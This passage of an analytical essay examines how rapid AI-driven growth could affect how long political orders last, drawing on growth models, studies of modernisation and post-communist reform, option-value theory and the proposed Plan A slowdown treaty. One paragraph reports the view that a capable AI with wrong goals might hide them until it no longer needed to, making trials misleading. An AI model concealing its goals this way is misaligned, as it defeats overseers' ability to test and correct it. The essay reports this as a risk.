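Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. Output would become infinite, with a median date of 2047. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it could either expand enormously or collapse. He does not expect output to literally become infinite. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

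Paul Christiano also favours continuous acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* supports this reading of DeLong's data, in which growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) disputes it, finding premodern data mostly too unreliable to show this trend. Garfinkel thinks a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. A reply in the discussion objects that a model with separate modes has more adjustable numbers and still fits the period since 1500 badly, when the data are best. Neither view explains why growth stopped accelerating after about 1970.

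The choice between modes and continuous acceleration makes less difference to the durability of an order than it seems. If each order lasts for five doublings, then in Roodman's model each would last only about a seventh as long as the one before. If Garfinkel is right, however, history gives much less reason to expect another acceleration, and the case for one has to rest on what AI can do.

Whichever model is right, a political order can end before a growth era does or outlast it. The Roman Empire and many Chinese dynasties began and ended within the farming era, while Parliament was already about 500 years old when industry took off. Even if we knew that an era would last nine months, we could not infer how long its government would last.

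### When inventions run out

Growth this fast could not last long. Hanson considers a "slow" new mode in which output doubles every two years. Even if it lasted 20 doublings, more than any human era so far, it would be over in 40 years, and he expects the economy to reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky argues that we should expect such limits not long after growth takes off, whether past growth came in separate modes or accelerated continuously.

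Fast progress would sooner bring technological maturity, the point at which people have invented nearly everything important. Until then, an invention can threaten rulers by giving their opponents something the rulers cannot match, or by making the source of the rulers' power less valuable. After that point, neither is likely to happen again, and rulers could prepare for nearly every weapon and means of communication that anyone would ever have.

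Technological maturity would not remove every danger. People might take decades to adopt the last inventions, and new religions or political movements can arise without new technology. Wars and disputed successions could still end an order unless AI removed their causes too. Growth might also stop because resources ran out, before all the important discoveries had been made.

Faster growth could therefore make orders short-lived at first and long-lived afterwards. This example uses the same illustrative risks as before and assumes that 20 doublings remain before inventions run out. With 25-year doublings, this takes 500 years, and an order that exists at the start has a 3% chance of surviving them. With monthly doublings, it takes 20 months, and the chance is 36%. In the monthly case, the order has an even chance of falling within 14 months, but if it lasts until inventions run out, it then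 faces only the 0.5% yearly risk.

| Yearly risk after maturity | Average life with 25-year doublings | Average life with monthly doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 145 years | 74 years |
| 0.05% | 199 years | 731 years |

In the first row, fast growth shortens the order's average life. In the second, where AI has removed nine-tenths of the remaining risk, fast growth more than triples it. But if each rapid doubling is four times as dangerous, the average falls from 731 years to about 37. The effect of speed therefore depends mainly on how well institutions cope with rapid change and how safe they become once it stops.

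The order that lasts may also differ from the one that existed at the start. Several governments might fall during those 20 months, and the lack of new inventions would then protect whichever one held power at the end. That government might hold power because it governed well, because it was the most ruthless, or because its rivals happened to fall first.

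## Building new institutions and inheriting old ones

How well institutions cope with rapid change became a practical question in the 1950s and 1960s, when dozens of new states were trying to industrialise within a generation. Officials in Washington mostly expected prosperity to make them stable, but the economist Mancur Olson and the political scientist Samuel Huntington thought rapid change could bring down these countries' governments.

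### Why change can outrun institutions

In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, Huntington (1968) argued that coups, riots and insurgencies had spread through Asia, Africa and Latin America because new groups were entering politics faster than their countries could build institutions to deal with them. People who move to a city, learn to read or buy a radio start to expect more and take their demands to the government. Parties, legislatures and civil services can turn such demands into decisions. Where these institutions are weak, students, soldiers and crowds act on their demands directly.

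He wrote the argument as three ratios:

social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration

social frustration ÷ opportunities to get ahead = political participation

political participation ÷ strength of institutions = political instability

Nobody can measure these quantities on a common scale, so the ratios are only a sketch, but they show why speed matters. If participation doubles in five years and institutions need thirty years to double in strength, the country is unstable for a long time even though the two end up in balance.

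Huntington's best evidence concerns rates of change. Across 67 countries, the pace of change in schooling, urbanisation and similar indicators between 1935 and 1962 correlated at about 0.65 with political instability between 1955 and 1961. Countries with more children in primary school had far fewer revolutions, but countries where enrolment was growing quickly were less stable. Huntington also thought countries that modernised later had less time to adjust. By one historian's dating, modernising leaders took 183 years to consolidate their power in England, but an average of 29 years in countries that began in the early twentieth century.

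Samuel Huntington's idea of order has nothing to do with justice. He counted the Soviet Union, along with the United States and Britain, among the countries whose governments really governed. In a foreword to a later edition of Huntington's book, Francis Fukuyama called the Soviet government's strength something of a Potemkin village, because many Soviet citizens, including senior party members, had stopped believing in the system.

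Olson (1963), in *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, argues against the belief that growth brings stability. Fast growth loosens people's ties to family, class and village. It also creates newly rich people who want political power to match their wealth, and newly poor people who resent losing what they had. The losers may even be the majority. If five families each earn 100, and growth doubles one family's income while the other four each lose 10, average income rises to 112 but the typical family is poorer. Inflation can have the same effect when prices rise faster than wages. Olson's examples include Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Castro, both of which had grown quickly.

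The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006) judges Olson's argument at least half right but finds some of the evidence poor. Olson treated a rise in the Czechoslovak communist vote during the 1950s as a sign of discontent, although the communists controlled those elections. The essay also argues that industrialisation was calmer in Britain than in Germany less because of its pace than because Britain had rules that people understood and accepted. Japan and West Germany grew very fast after 1945 and were stable, under rules that the Allies had largely imposed.

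### What later studies found

Huntington's figures already fit poorly with Olson's argument. Across 53 countries in the 1950s, faster economic growth went with less domestic violence. Most of that pattern came from rich countries, which had less violence and faster growth. Among countries with incomes below $500 a head, growth and violence were almost unrelated.

Later work casts doubt on the claim that growth itself is dangerous. *Income Growth and Revolutions* (Knutsen 2014) studied 150 countries between 1919 and 2003 and found that low short-term growth made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely. Olson's argument could still hold if growth raises expectations and revolution comes when growth stops. Revolutions do occur more often after a boom and bust, but Knutsen attributes this mostly to the bust. Daniel Treisman found that faster growth improves a leader's chances of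 staying in office in the short run. Higher income does lead to more democratic government, but usually 10 to 20 years later and after the leader has fallen.

Rapid urbanisation has not proved especially dangerous. Buhaug and Urdal (2013), in *An urbanization bomb*, compared 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa since 1960 and found little sign that fast population growth caused unrest. Disorder was associated with inconsistent political institutions, economic shocks and ongoing civil wars. *Rural-Urban Migration, Inequality and Urban Social Disorder*, which covers 34 African and Asian cities, also finds that rural migration does not in itself cause upheaval.

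Huntington's argument about institutions has held up better. *Political Institutions and Street Protests in Latin America* (2009) found that people in 17 Latin American countries were more likely to protest where institutions were weak and more likely to use official channels where institutions were strong. Elizabeth Ann Kelley tested Huntington's model on 27 European societies and found only a weak association between the rate of change and instability. In the less developed societies, instability was greater where social mobilisation outpaced economic growth, once she allowed for differences in institutions and repression.

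All of these studies cover growth within the historical range, where 10% a year is exceptional, so they can't rule out a threshold beyond which even strong institutions fail. But they suggest that a sustained AI boom would be less dangerous to a government than one that collapsed, and that the state of its institutions beforehand would matter a great deal.

### How long institutions take to build

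The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* (2011) estimates how long a country would take to reach a basic standard of government if it improved as fast as the twentieth century's quickest reformers. The estimates use experts' ratings of governments and draw on Pritchett and de Weijer's *Fragile States* (2010).

| Basic standard | Years at the average pace of the 20 fastest countries | Years at the pace of the single fastest |
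|---|---|---|
| Military out of politics | 17 | 10 |
| Functioning bureaucracy | 20 | 12 |
| Corruption under reasonable control | 27 | 14 |
| Effective government | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law | 41 | 17 |

The standard in each case is well below that of a country such as Denmark. Even so, none of these tasks would be finished within a takeoff of a year or two, and most would take longer than the decade into which MacAskill and Moorhouse compress a century of technology.

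One reason for the delay is that a new institution can fail if people rely on it too soon. *Lessons from National and International Responses*, a chapter of the World Bank report, calls this premature load-bearing. When Kenya and Pakistan raised their official tariffs, customs officers collected more money until the rate reached about 60%. Above that, collections stopped rising, because importers had more to gain from bribing the officers. A law that puts too much strain on its enforcers can therefore corrupt them, which makes the public trust the next law less.

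These times may overstate how long reform has to take. The Center for Global Development's *Results Not Receipts* argues that institutions can change faster than the usual indicators register. Ratings based on experts' impressions may lag behind real improvements, because a country's reputation changes slowly. The fastest reformers also had no advanced AI to help them. Even if the true times were half as long, a country that began with nothing would still need most of a decade to build a functioning bureaucracy.

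### What revolutions keep

Most new orders keep parts of the old one. *Institutional inheritance* means the offices, laws, habits and trained people they take over. In the classic account, *The Old Regime and the French Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville argues that the revolutionaries kept much more of the monarchy than they believed.

Tocqueville read the correspondence of the royal administration and found that the state had tried to run France from the centre even before the Revolution. The king's council made the rules, and officials called intendants applied them in the provinces. A parish that wanted to repair its church tower needed the council's permission, which took at least a year and usually two or three. The revolutionaries abolished the intendants and handed local government to elected councils. In 1800 Napoleon appointed a prefect to run each department, and the prefects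 had much the same role as the intendants. Tocqueville concluded that centralisation survived because it was the one part of the old constitution that suited the new society.

Prefects went on working under two emperors, restored kings and several republics, and France still has them. The administration was far more durable than any of the regimes it served. Tocqueville thought it even made regimes easier to replace, since whoever seized Paris could use it to govern the rest of the country. He also considered it bad for liberty, because people who had never managed their own affairs looked to the state for everything.

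Huntington points out that Americans brought their political institutions from seventeenth-century England and never had to create a government from scratch. Western Europe and Japan rebuilt quickly after 1945, which the World Bank attributes partly to their long institutional history and educated populations. *The Age of the State and Sociopolitical Destabilization* finds more generally that older states are at lower risk of breakdown. Some of that association must arise because fragile states seldom survive long enough to become old.

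Keeping old institutions can mean keeping the people who ran an unjust system. During South Africa's transition from apartheid, negotiators guaranteed white civil servants long-term employment. The guarantee kept their skills in government and reassured people who could have obstructed the change, but it also protected the careers of officials who had administered apartheid.

### What an AI transition would inherit

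If the takeoff is fast, the institutions that govern it will mostly be the ones that exist when it begins. In 1971, the states took 100 days to ratify the amendment that lowered the US voting age to 18, the quickest ratification of any amendment to the Constitution. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. A takeoff of a few months could be over before a legislature finished its hearings.

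Existing states would contribute courts, tax offices, armies and people who are used to obeying them. Constitutions would contribute rules about who may give orders and when they must leave office. Treaties on trade and nuclear weapons would contribute forums and inspectors, though their drafters did not have superintelligence in mind. AI companies would contribute boards, charters and shareholder agreements written for running a business. In MacAskill and Hadshar's scenario, where the first AGI project becomes a world government in practice, such a board would have powers that voters had not granted it.

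Part of this inheritance might stop working without anyone repealing it. If obedient AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an illegal order, the constitution would lose some of its force. Like Napoleon, the new ruler would have an efficient administration that serves whoever is in charge, but with fewer people in it who might object.

A long timeline would help even if the takeoff lasted only a month, because governments could use the years before it to prepare new institutions.

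### The post-communist experiment

The closest thing to a test of speed began in 1989, when communist rule started to collapse in Europe. Within a few years, more than two dozen countries with similar starting points were moving from central planning to markets at very different speeds. Supporters of *shock therapy* wanted governments to free prices, open trade, cut subsidies and privatise state companies as quickly as possible. *Gradualists* wanted to spread these steps over years, so that courts, regulators and new businesses could develop alongside them.

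In *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism* (2000), Vladimir Popov compared 28 countries, including China and Vietnam, and found that the speed of liberalisation did little to explain how far output fell in the early years. The fall depended more on how distorted the economy had been under planning and how well the state kept functioning. One of his signs of a failing state was a collapse in government revenue as a share of output, which leaves police and courts without money. Returning to the question in 2007, he found that liberalisation helped growth once recovery had begun, while strong institutions helped throughout.

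Sergio Godoy and Joseph Stiglitz (2006), in *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries*, studied more than twenty countries after eleven years. They found that faster privatisation was associated with slower growth, contrary to earlier studies, and that good legal institutions were associated with faster growth.

Oleh Havrylyshyn (2007) defended rapid reform in *Fifteen Years of Transformation in the Post-Communist World*. He sorted the countries of Europe and the former Soviet Union by the pace of their reforms and reported that the fastest reformers had done best on income, poverty and foreign investment. They had also built better institutions, which he took as evidence against waiting to build institutions before freeing markets.

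| Study | Countries | Kind of speed | Finding | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | 28, including China and Vietnam | Liberalisation | Little benefit during the slump, some during recovery | Whether Asian farm economies are comparable |
| Godoy and Stiglitz | More than 20 | Privatisation | Faster went with slower growth | Whether weak economies privatised differently in the first place |
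| Havrylyshyn | Post-communist Europe and the former Soviet Union | Reform as a whole | Fast and sustained reform went with the best results | Whether only capable states could sustain it |

Whether Poland counts as a fast reformer depends on the definition of speed. It freed most prices in January 1990 but took many years to privatise its large companies, so both camps can claim its success. Havrylyshyn's best performers were countries that began quickly and kept going, and he groups Russia and others that began quickly and then faltered separately. A government needs competent officials and public support to keep going, so his comparison partly reflects the strength countries started with. Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and the Baltic states, his successful fast reformers, also all joined the European Union in 2004, and the prospect of membership had given them a model for reform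 and a reason to follow it.

A better argument for speed is that slow reform gives its early winners time to capture the state and block further changes. In *Winners Take All* (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman observed that the main opponents of further reform were often people whom the first steps had made rich. For example, a manager who can buy oil at the controlled domestic price and sell it abroad at the world price wants the reform to stop there. If such people capture the state, a half-finished reform can last for years. Gradualists can reply that fast privatisation also created oligarchs, as it did in Russia.

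These studies mostly measure growth, which is a poor guide to whether a political order will last. The World Bank's homicide figures are another indicator. Russia's murder rate peaked at 18 per 100,000 people in 1993 and again at 20 in 2001. Between 1990 and 1994 homicides rose in nearly every other former Soviet republic, and the exceptions were Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, two of the most reluctant reformers. But the Soviet state was breaking up at the same time, so fast reform was not the only possible cause. Estonia's rate reached 20 in 1994, yet the democratic constitution it adopted in 1992 is still in force. The dictatorships in Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan have also lasted, and each survived the death of its first president.

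Inheriting working institutions seems to matter more to whether a new order lasts than the speed of change does. East Germany changed fastest. It joined West Germany less than a year after the Berlin Wall fell and took over its constitution, currency and legal system, along with thousands of western officials to run them. Much of East Germany's industry collapsed, but the political order held. Its people did not have to build institutions quickly because West Germany already had them. No country could borrow tested institutions for governing superintelligence, because none exist.

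### A queue that people leave

An economic model shows that rapid automation can cause permanent losses when the capacity to retrain workers is limited. *Too Fast to Adjust* (Eduardo Levy Yeyati, Inter-American Development Bank, April 2026) compares economies that automate the same share of work at different speeds. In the model, displaced workers enter retraining, and some give up and leave the labour force for good.

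Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If *i* is the share of workers whom automation eventually displaces and *κ* is the speed of adoption, the flow of newly displaced workers peaks at

*iκ*/4

Suppose AI eventually displaces 40% of workers. If the middle 80% of that change takes ten years, displacement peaks at about 4.4% of the workforce a year. If it takes one year, the peak is about 3.7% a month, and displaced workers enter the training system ten times as fast. As queues for training lengthen and the growing number of retrained workers pushes wages down, more people give up on retraining.

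The model produces winners and losers at once, much as Olson described. Wages for people who stay in work eventually rise higher after fast adoption because so many others have dropped out, so wages alone would make the fast transition look better. Companies adopt AI faster than is best for society because none of them bears the burden of the queues it lengthens. The slowest adoption is not best either, and the best speed rises as retraining improves.

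Some of this follows from the assumptions. Levy Yeyati assumes that nobody who leaves the labour force ever returns, which makes the loss permanent. The basic version of the model also leaves out productivity gains, which could pay for pensions or better training. Whether people without jobs would destabilise a government is a question for political science. Huntington thought that education made discontent more dangerous, with unemployed graduates more likely to plan revolutions and people with only primary schooling more likely to commit scattered violence. It would be an unusually hard test of his idea if AI displaced lawyers and programmers first.

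### Could AI speed up institutions too?

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a page on risks to humanity's survival, compares society to a driver whose perfect brakes do not help if an obstacle appears too late to react. The page also lists an important reply, that AI would speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them as well as the dangers themselves.

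AI could also speed up the building of institutions. AI systems could draft laws in an afternoon, check them against every existing statute, and simulate how companies might evade them. They could process benefit claims, audit customs officers, and train replacements for displaced workers. Diplomats could use them to search thousands of possible treaties for one that every side prefers to no agreement. A new state with these tools might build a functioning bureaucracy in much less than twelve years, the fastest time any country managed in the twentieth century.

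How much AI can speed up institution-building depends on the steps that people cannot delegate. Suppose building an institution takes 20 years, and five of those years go to things only people can do, such as holding elections, arguing about what is fair and seeing whether officials keep their word. If AI makes everything else a hundred times faster, the work still takes just over five years, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below five.

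Building trust is probably the slowest of these steps. In the World Bank chapter's example, an Afghan villager who supports the government would still be foolish to inform on the Taliban unless the neighbours do too, and each neighbour faces the same choice. People learn what others will do by watching them over time, and one public betrayal can destroy the trust earned by years of good conduct. The chapter concludes that escaping this kind of mistrust takes at least a generation. An AI system could supply better evidence that officials were honest, but people would first have to trust the system and whoever controlled it.

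People might quickly learn to trust the systems if they proved reliable, as many now follow a navigation app without checking a map. But trusting a route is easier than trusting a government, because a driver finds out within minutes whether the route was right and can ignore the next suggestion.

An order that rests on force needs much less slow human work than one that rests on consent, since a ruler could install a loyal AI police force as fast as factories could build it. If a takeoff is quick, a ruler may therefore be able to govern by coercion years before institutions based on consent could be built. People who want such institutions would need to have them working before the takeoff begins.

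## Reversible steps, learning and interim arrangements

If a takeoff leaves too little time to build and test new institutions, people can still try to avoid irreversible steps. A revisable order gives them a chance to correct its mistakes later, but it also gives opponents a chance to dismantle it even if it works well. Reversibility therefore makes both good and bad orders less durable. Economists have studied the choice between committing and waiting since the 1970s, at first mainly in decisions about forests.

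### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows what it is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who spares a forest can still fell it later, but felling it is irreversible. Both papers conclude that planners who compare only average outcomes will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

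*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, lists three requirements for the argument: the outcome must be uncertain, the decision must be hard to reverse, and the planner must learn something by waiting.

The same reasoning applies to a political order. Suppose a new order has a 60% chance of turning out good, worth +10, and a 40% chance of turning out bad, worth −10. Rejecting it is worth 0.

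| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now, permanently | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Wait at a cost of 1 and learn for certain which it is | 0.6 × 10 − 1 | 5 |
| Wait at a cost of 1 for a test that is right 80% of the time | 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 − 1 | 3 |
| Wait at a cost of 1 and learn nothing | 2 − 1 | 1 |
| Start now and withdraw at a cost of 2 if it is bad | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 | 5.2 |

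Waiting for certain knowledge is worth 3 more than committing because it avoids the bad order. Waiting would still be the better choice if it lost anything less than 4. If people recognise a bad order before it does much harm, as the last row assumes, and can withdraw with little loss, starting at once is slightly better than waiting.

Waiting has less advantage over committing when a good order is more likely. If the chance of a good order were 90%, committing and waiting for certain knowledge would both be worth 8. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world. People who disagree about whether to commit to an AI-governed order may likewise disagree mostly about how good it would be.

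Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the case for caution also holds widely when a decision-maker can commit by degrees. But waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where the planet warms while governments wait for better science. With AI, a rival might use the delay to impose a bad order. If that order is worth −10, waiting for certain knowledge is worth less than committing now once the chance of this happening exceeds about 19%.

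### Starting because one can stop

Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland applied similar reasoning to economic reform in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (1995). In their model, a government wants to introduce two reforms that work well only together. Nobody knows in advance whether the result will be good, and the government needs majority support. It can introduce both reforms at once, or introduce one, let people see how things are going, and then ask whether to continue or turn back. Introducing both at once shows sooner whether the result is good, but a single reform is easier to undo.

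Suppose the full package of two reforms has a 40% chance of being worth +10 and is otherwise worth −10. Undoing both reforms means a loss of 8, and undoing only the first means a loss of 2. Introducing both at once is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8, so the majority refuses. If going in stages loses 1 through delay and disruption, and the first reform shows how the whole package would turn out, the staged version is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 1.8, and the majority accepts it because it can turn back after the first reform.

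In the model, the first reform is unattractive by itself, so people have a reason either to finish the reforms or to return to the old system. Real reforms can stall halfway if the first step makes some people rich, as Hellman observed of managers who profited from partly freed prices. Dewatripont and Roland therefore stress the order of the steps. Starting with a reform that benefits many people creates supporters for the next one.

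Other reformers have wanted to move so fast that nobody could turn back. Anatoly Chubais, who ran Russia's privatisation programme in the 1990s, later described every factory sold as a nail in the coffin of communism. In the example, if undoing the full package cost more than 10, even a later government that hated it would keep it, because undoing it would be worse than living with it. The reform would last whether or not it was any good. A majority is also less willing to agree to a reform that is hard to reverse, so this strategy suits governments that can act without majority consent. The post-communist record does not show which approach works better, since countries with strong institutions did well at various speeds.

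If a government replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI systems within a year, the next government would inherit the AI systems but few people who remembered how to do the work. It might want to return to human administration but need a decade to train the people.

### Adopting a technology that is hard to abandon

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the harm will be greater the more capable the technology has become.

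A sector should switch when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

Here *μ* is the current estimated probability that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* the yearly rate at which it would strike if one does, *η* the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* the total loss if it could not. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%. Their product is 0.5%, so a sector should switch only if its extra yearly output exceeds 0.5% of *L*.

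Each year without a disaster makes one look less likely. With these numbers, the estimated probability falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later. If the old technology grows at 2% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector when the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 when it grows at 3.8%.

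Faster growth in a technology's capability is a reason to adopt it more slowly only if the damage it could do would exceed its benefits. The potential damage grows along with capability, and rapid growth makes the benefits lost to a short delay smaller relative to those still to come. If the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Without regulation, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it for the wrong uses first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-written disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt AI freely while the riskiest ones wait. Applied to the durability of an order, this would mean using AI in accounting or translation long before using it to command police and soldiers, because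 a mistake there could leave nobody able to reverse it.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for a takeoff, because the model works only if people discount the future at a higher rate than the new technology grows. An economy that doubled every year would not meet that condition. Acemoglu and Lensman also advise caution about their conclusions.

They also assume that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replies that some harms appear only in use. Researchers cannot easily find out in a laboratory how millions of students will respond to AI that writes essays. The AI may discourage them from learning to write, but it may also give them better tutors.

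Gans's model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. A benefit in the second period counts for 90% as much as one in the first. The best level of adoption in the first period is then as follows:

| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | People learn by use and can stop | People learn by use but cannot stop |
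|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everywhere | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| 30% | Everywhere | Everywhere | 59% of the economy |
| 35% | Nowhere | Everywhere | 46% of the economy |
| 45% | Nowhere | Everywhere | Nowhere |

Even a pessimist should try a technology widely if people can later abandon it, because the trial reveals the harm. If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn gives moderate optimists and moderate pessimists a reason to prefer a partial trial. Faster adoption is therefore a sensible way to learn only if it remains reversible or the early commitment is small.

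An order that relies on AI would have some faults that simulations can reveal and others that appear only with use. Engineers can test in a simulation whether a robot refuses an unlawful command, but it would take years of use to learn whether courts stay independent once AI drafts most of their judgments. A one-year takeoff might leave no time for even one trial of that length.

Some faults might escape both methods. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer needed to. A trial of such a system would produce years of reassuring evidence, but we could not conclude from it, as we usually would, that the system was safe.

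### Plan A

Kokotajlo's group published a detailed design for a reversible transition in July 2026. The scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group calls Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 rests, according to 80,000 Hours, on four principles:

- Governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research.
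- Companies publish how they design and train their leading systems, though conversations with customers stay private.
- Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.
- If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the computing power that they have added since it began.

The last principle addresses a danger that the delay would create. Companies would keep building data centres while the deal lasted, and Kokotajlo thinks they might end up with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. If the parties then resumed racing, they would move much faster than if there had been no deal. Plan A would therefore give each side the means to destroy the other's new data centres. China might hold switches that disable American chips, and the United States might hold switches that disable Chinese ones. Or the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China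 might build its in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without bloodshed. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the timetable in *Introducing Plan A*. Inspectors would monitor at least 98.5% of AI chips, and both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Alexander warns against going too slowly, because arms-control deals tend to break down. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.

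Even under the slowdown, output would grow faster than at any time in history. It would grow by about 85% around 2032, and governments would limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid work, and a public dividend would support the rest.

This growth weakens the claim that the transition is reversible. Destroying the new data centres would restore the earlier balance of computing power, but it would not bring back the jobs, skills and companies that AI had replaced, and nobody could withdraw the published research. After five annual doublings, an economy would be 32 times as large and would depend heavily on the machines that would have to be destroyed. In Dewatripont and Roland's terms, the cost of turning back rises every year, so the option is worth most at the beginning.

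The plan also ends with a step that would be very hard to undo. In Alexander's account, once researchers are certain that AI systems are trustworthy, around 2040, governments give those systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The handover is meant to stop any leader from launching missiles or staging a coup, so it works only if leaders cannot easily take control back. An arrangement that is so hard to reverse could protect a good order for a very long time, but it could also make the mistake permanent if the researchers were wrong about the systems.

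The group does not expect governments to adopt the plan. According to 80,000 Hours, the group gives something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports individual estimates of 3–15%. Kokotajlo has since revised his own, according to Lawfare. Friedman also cites the group's estimate that the deal would have a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is constant over time, that is about 6.5% a year, or an average life of 15 years for a deal that needs to last about ten.

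### Objections to Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticizing the plan, argues that the plan describes how rivals could destroy each other's computers but not how they would settle disputes before that point. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI learn on the job, and American regulators want to ban the method. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other by phone until they reach a compromise. The essay questions whether the plan relies on regular confrontations like the Cuban missile crisis.

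A state could also use the means of destroying data centres for purposes unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres. The essay adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. There would be no equally clear signal that a dangerous takeoff had begun, since the experts judging the evidence would probably disagree.

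Friedman fears that data centres designed to be vulnerable would tempt a government to strike early in a crisis, because they could not survive an attack as well-protected nuclear weapons can. Friedman also doubts that China and the United States could agree on terms, because letting Chinese companies catch up would make the deal attractive to the Chinese government but unacceptable to the American one.

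The critical essay also objects to the surveillance. Plan A would allow the equivalent of only 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to serve customers under a full guarantee that nobody stores their conversations, and the equivalent of 100 billion with no such guarantee. In a society that did nearly all its work through AI, governments would have the technical means to watch almost everything. An agreement meant to preserve future options could therefore help a signatory government eliminate them in its own country.

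Kokotajlo replied that the group had considered a more detailed procedure for disputes and would welcome a better one. He argued that openness about research would be an improvement even if governments had to improvise the rest. He thought every other path the group had considered, except a complete shutdown of advanced AI, would involve worse surveillance, and said the plan could work with much more privacy. His reply answers the complaint about the rules better than the complaint about power. Two governments that had agreed to protect privacy could later agree to stop protecting it, and ordinary citizens would have no switch of their own.

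Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that each side can withdraw, and an outside body to settle disputes. This approach is closer to Dewatripont and Roland's staged reform than Plan A is, because each step would be easy to undo and would show whether the parties kept their word. But it takes time, and if superintelligence is only a few years away, the early stages might still be under way when it arrives.

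### When temporary bodies become permanent

Another way to avoid a premature commitment is to give an institution an end date. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar propose temporary rules for an AGI coalition, with a binding promise to renegotiate them after a set number of years. The members would be democracies, each with a fixed share of the votes roughly in proportion to its size. If votes changed with population, a country could seize control by rapidly creating digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed, which is a further reason to revisit them.

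Their precedent is Intelsat, the international body that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. Its founding agreement of 1964 was explicitly interim and let the United States dominate at first, through a company called Comsat that managed the system and held about 61% of the votes. Other governments could accept this because the terms were temporary, and the first satellite was in orbit by April 1965. The members aimed to have permanent rules in force by the start of 1970 but took until 1973. The new rules reduced American power by capping any member's share of the votes on the governing board at 40%, with a few exceptions, and phasing out Comsat's role as manager.

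The interim terms stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones, so Comsat could have gained by stalling. But Comsat needed its partners, since a satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end, and other countries' share of the traffic was growing. By contrast, the leaders of an AGI project might, by the date of renegotiation, control systems that made the other members unnecessary. The interim body itself would then be the rising power in the commitment problem.

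Other temporary arrangements have lasted much longer than their founders expected.

| Arrangement | If nobody agreed on a replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreement, 1964 | It continued | Replaced in 1973 |
| General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, applied provisionally from 1948 | It continued | The World Trade Organization took over in 1995 |
| West Germany's Basic Law, 1949 | It continued | Still in force, now for all of Germany |
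| Taiwan's Temporary Provisions, 1948 | They continued | Repealed in 1991 |
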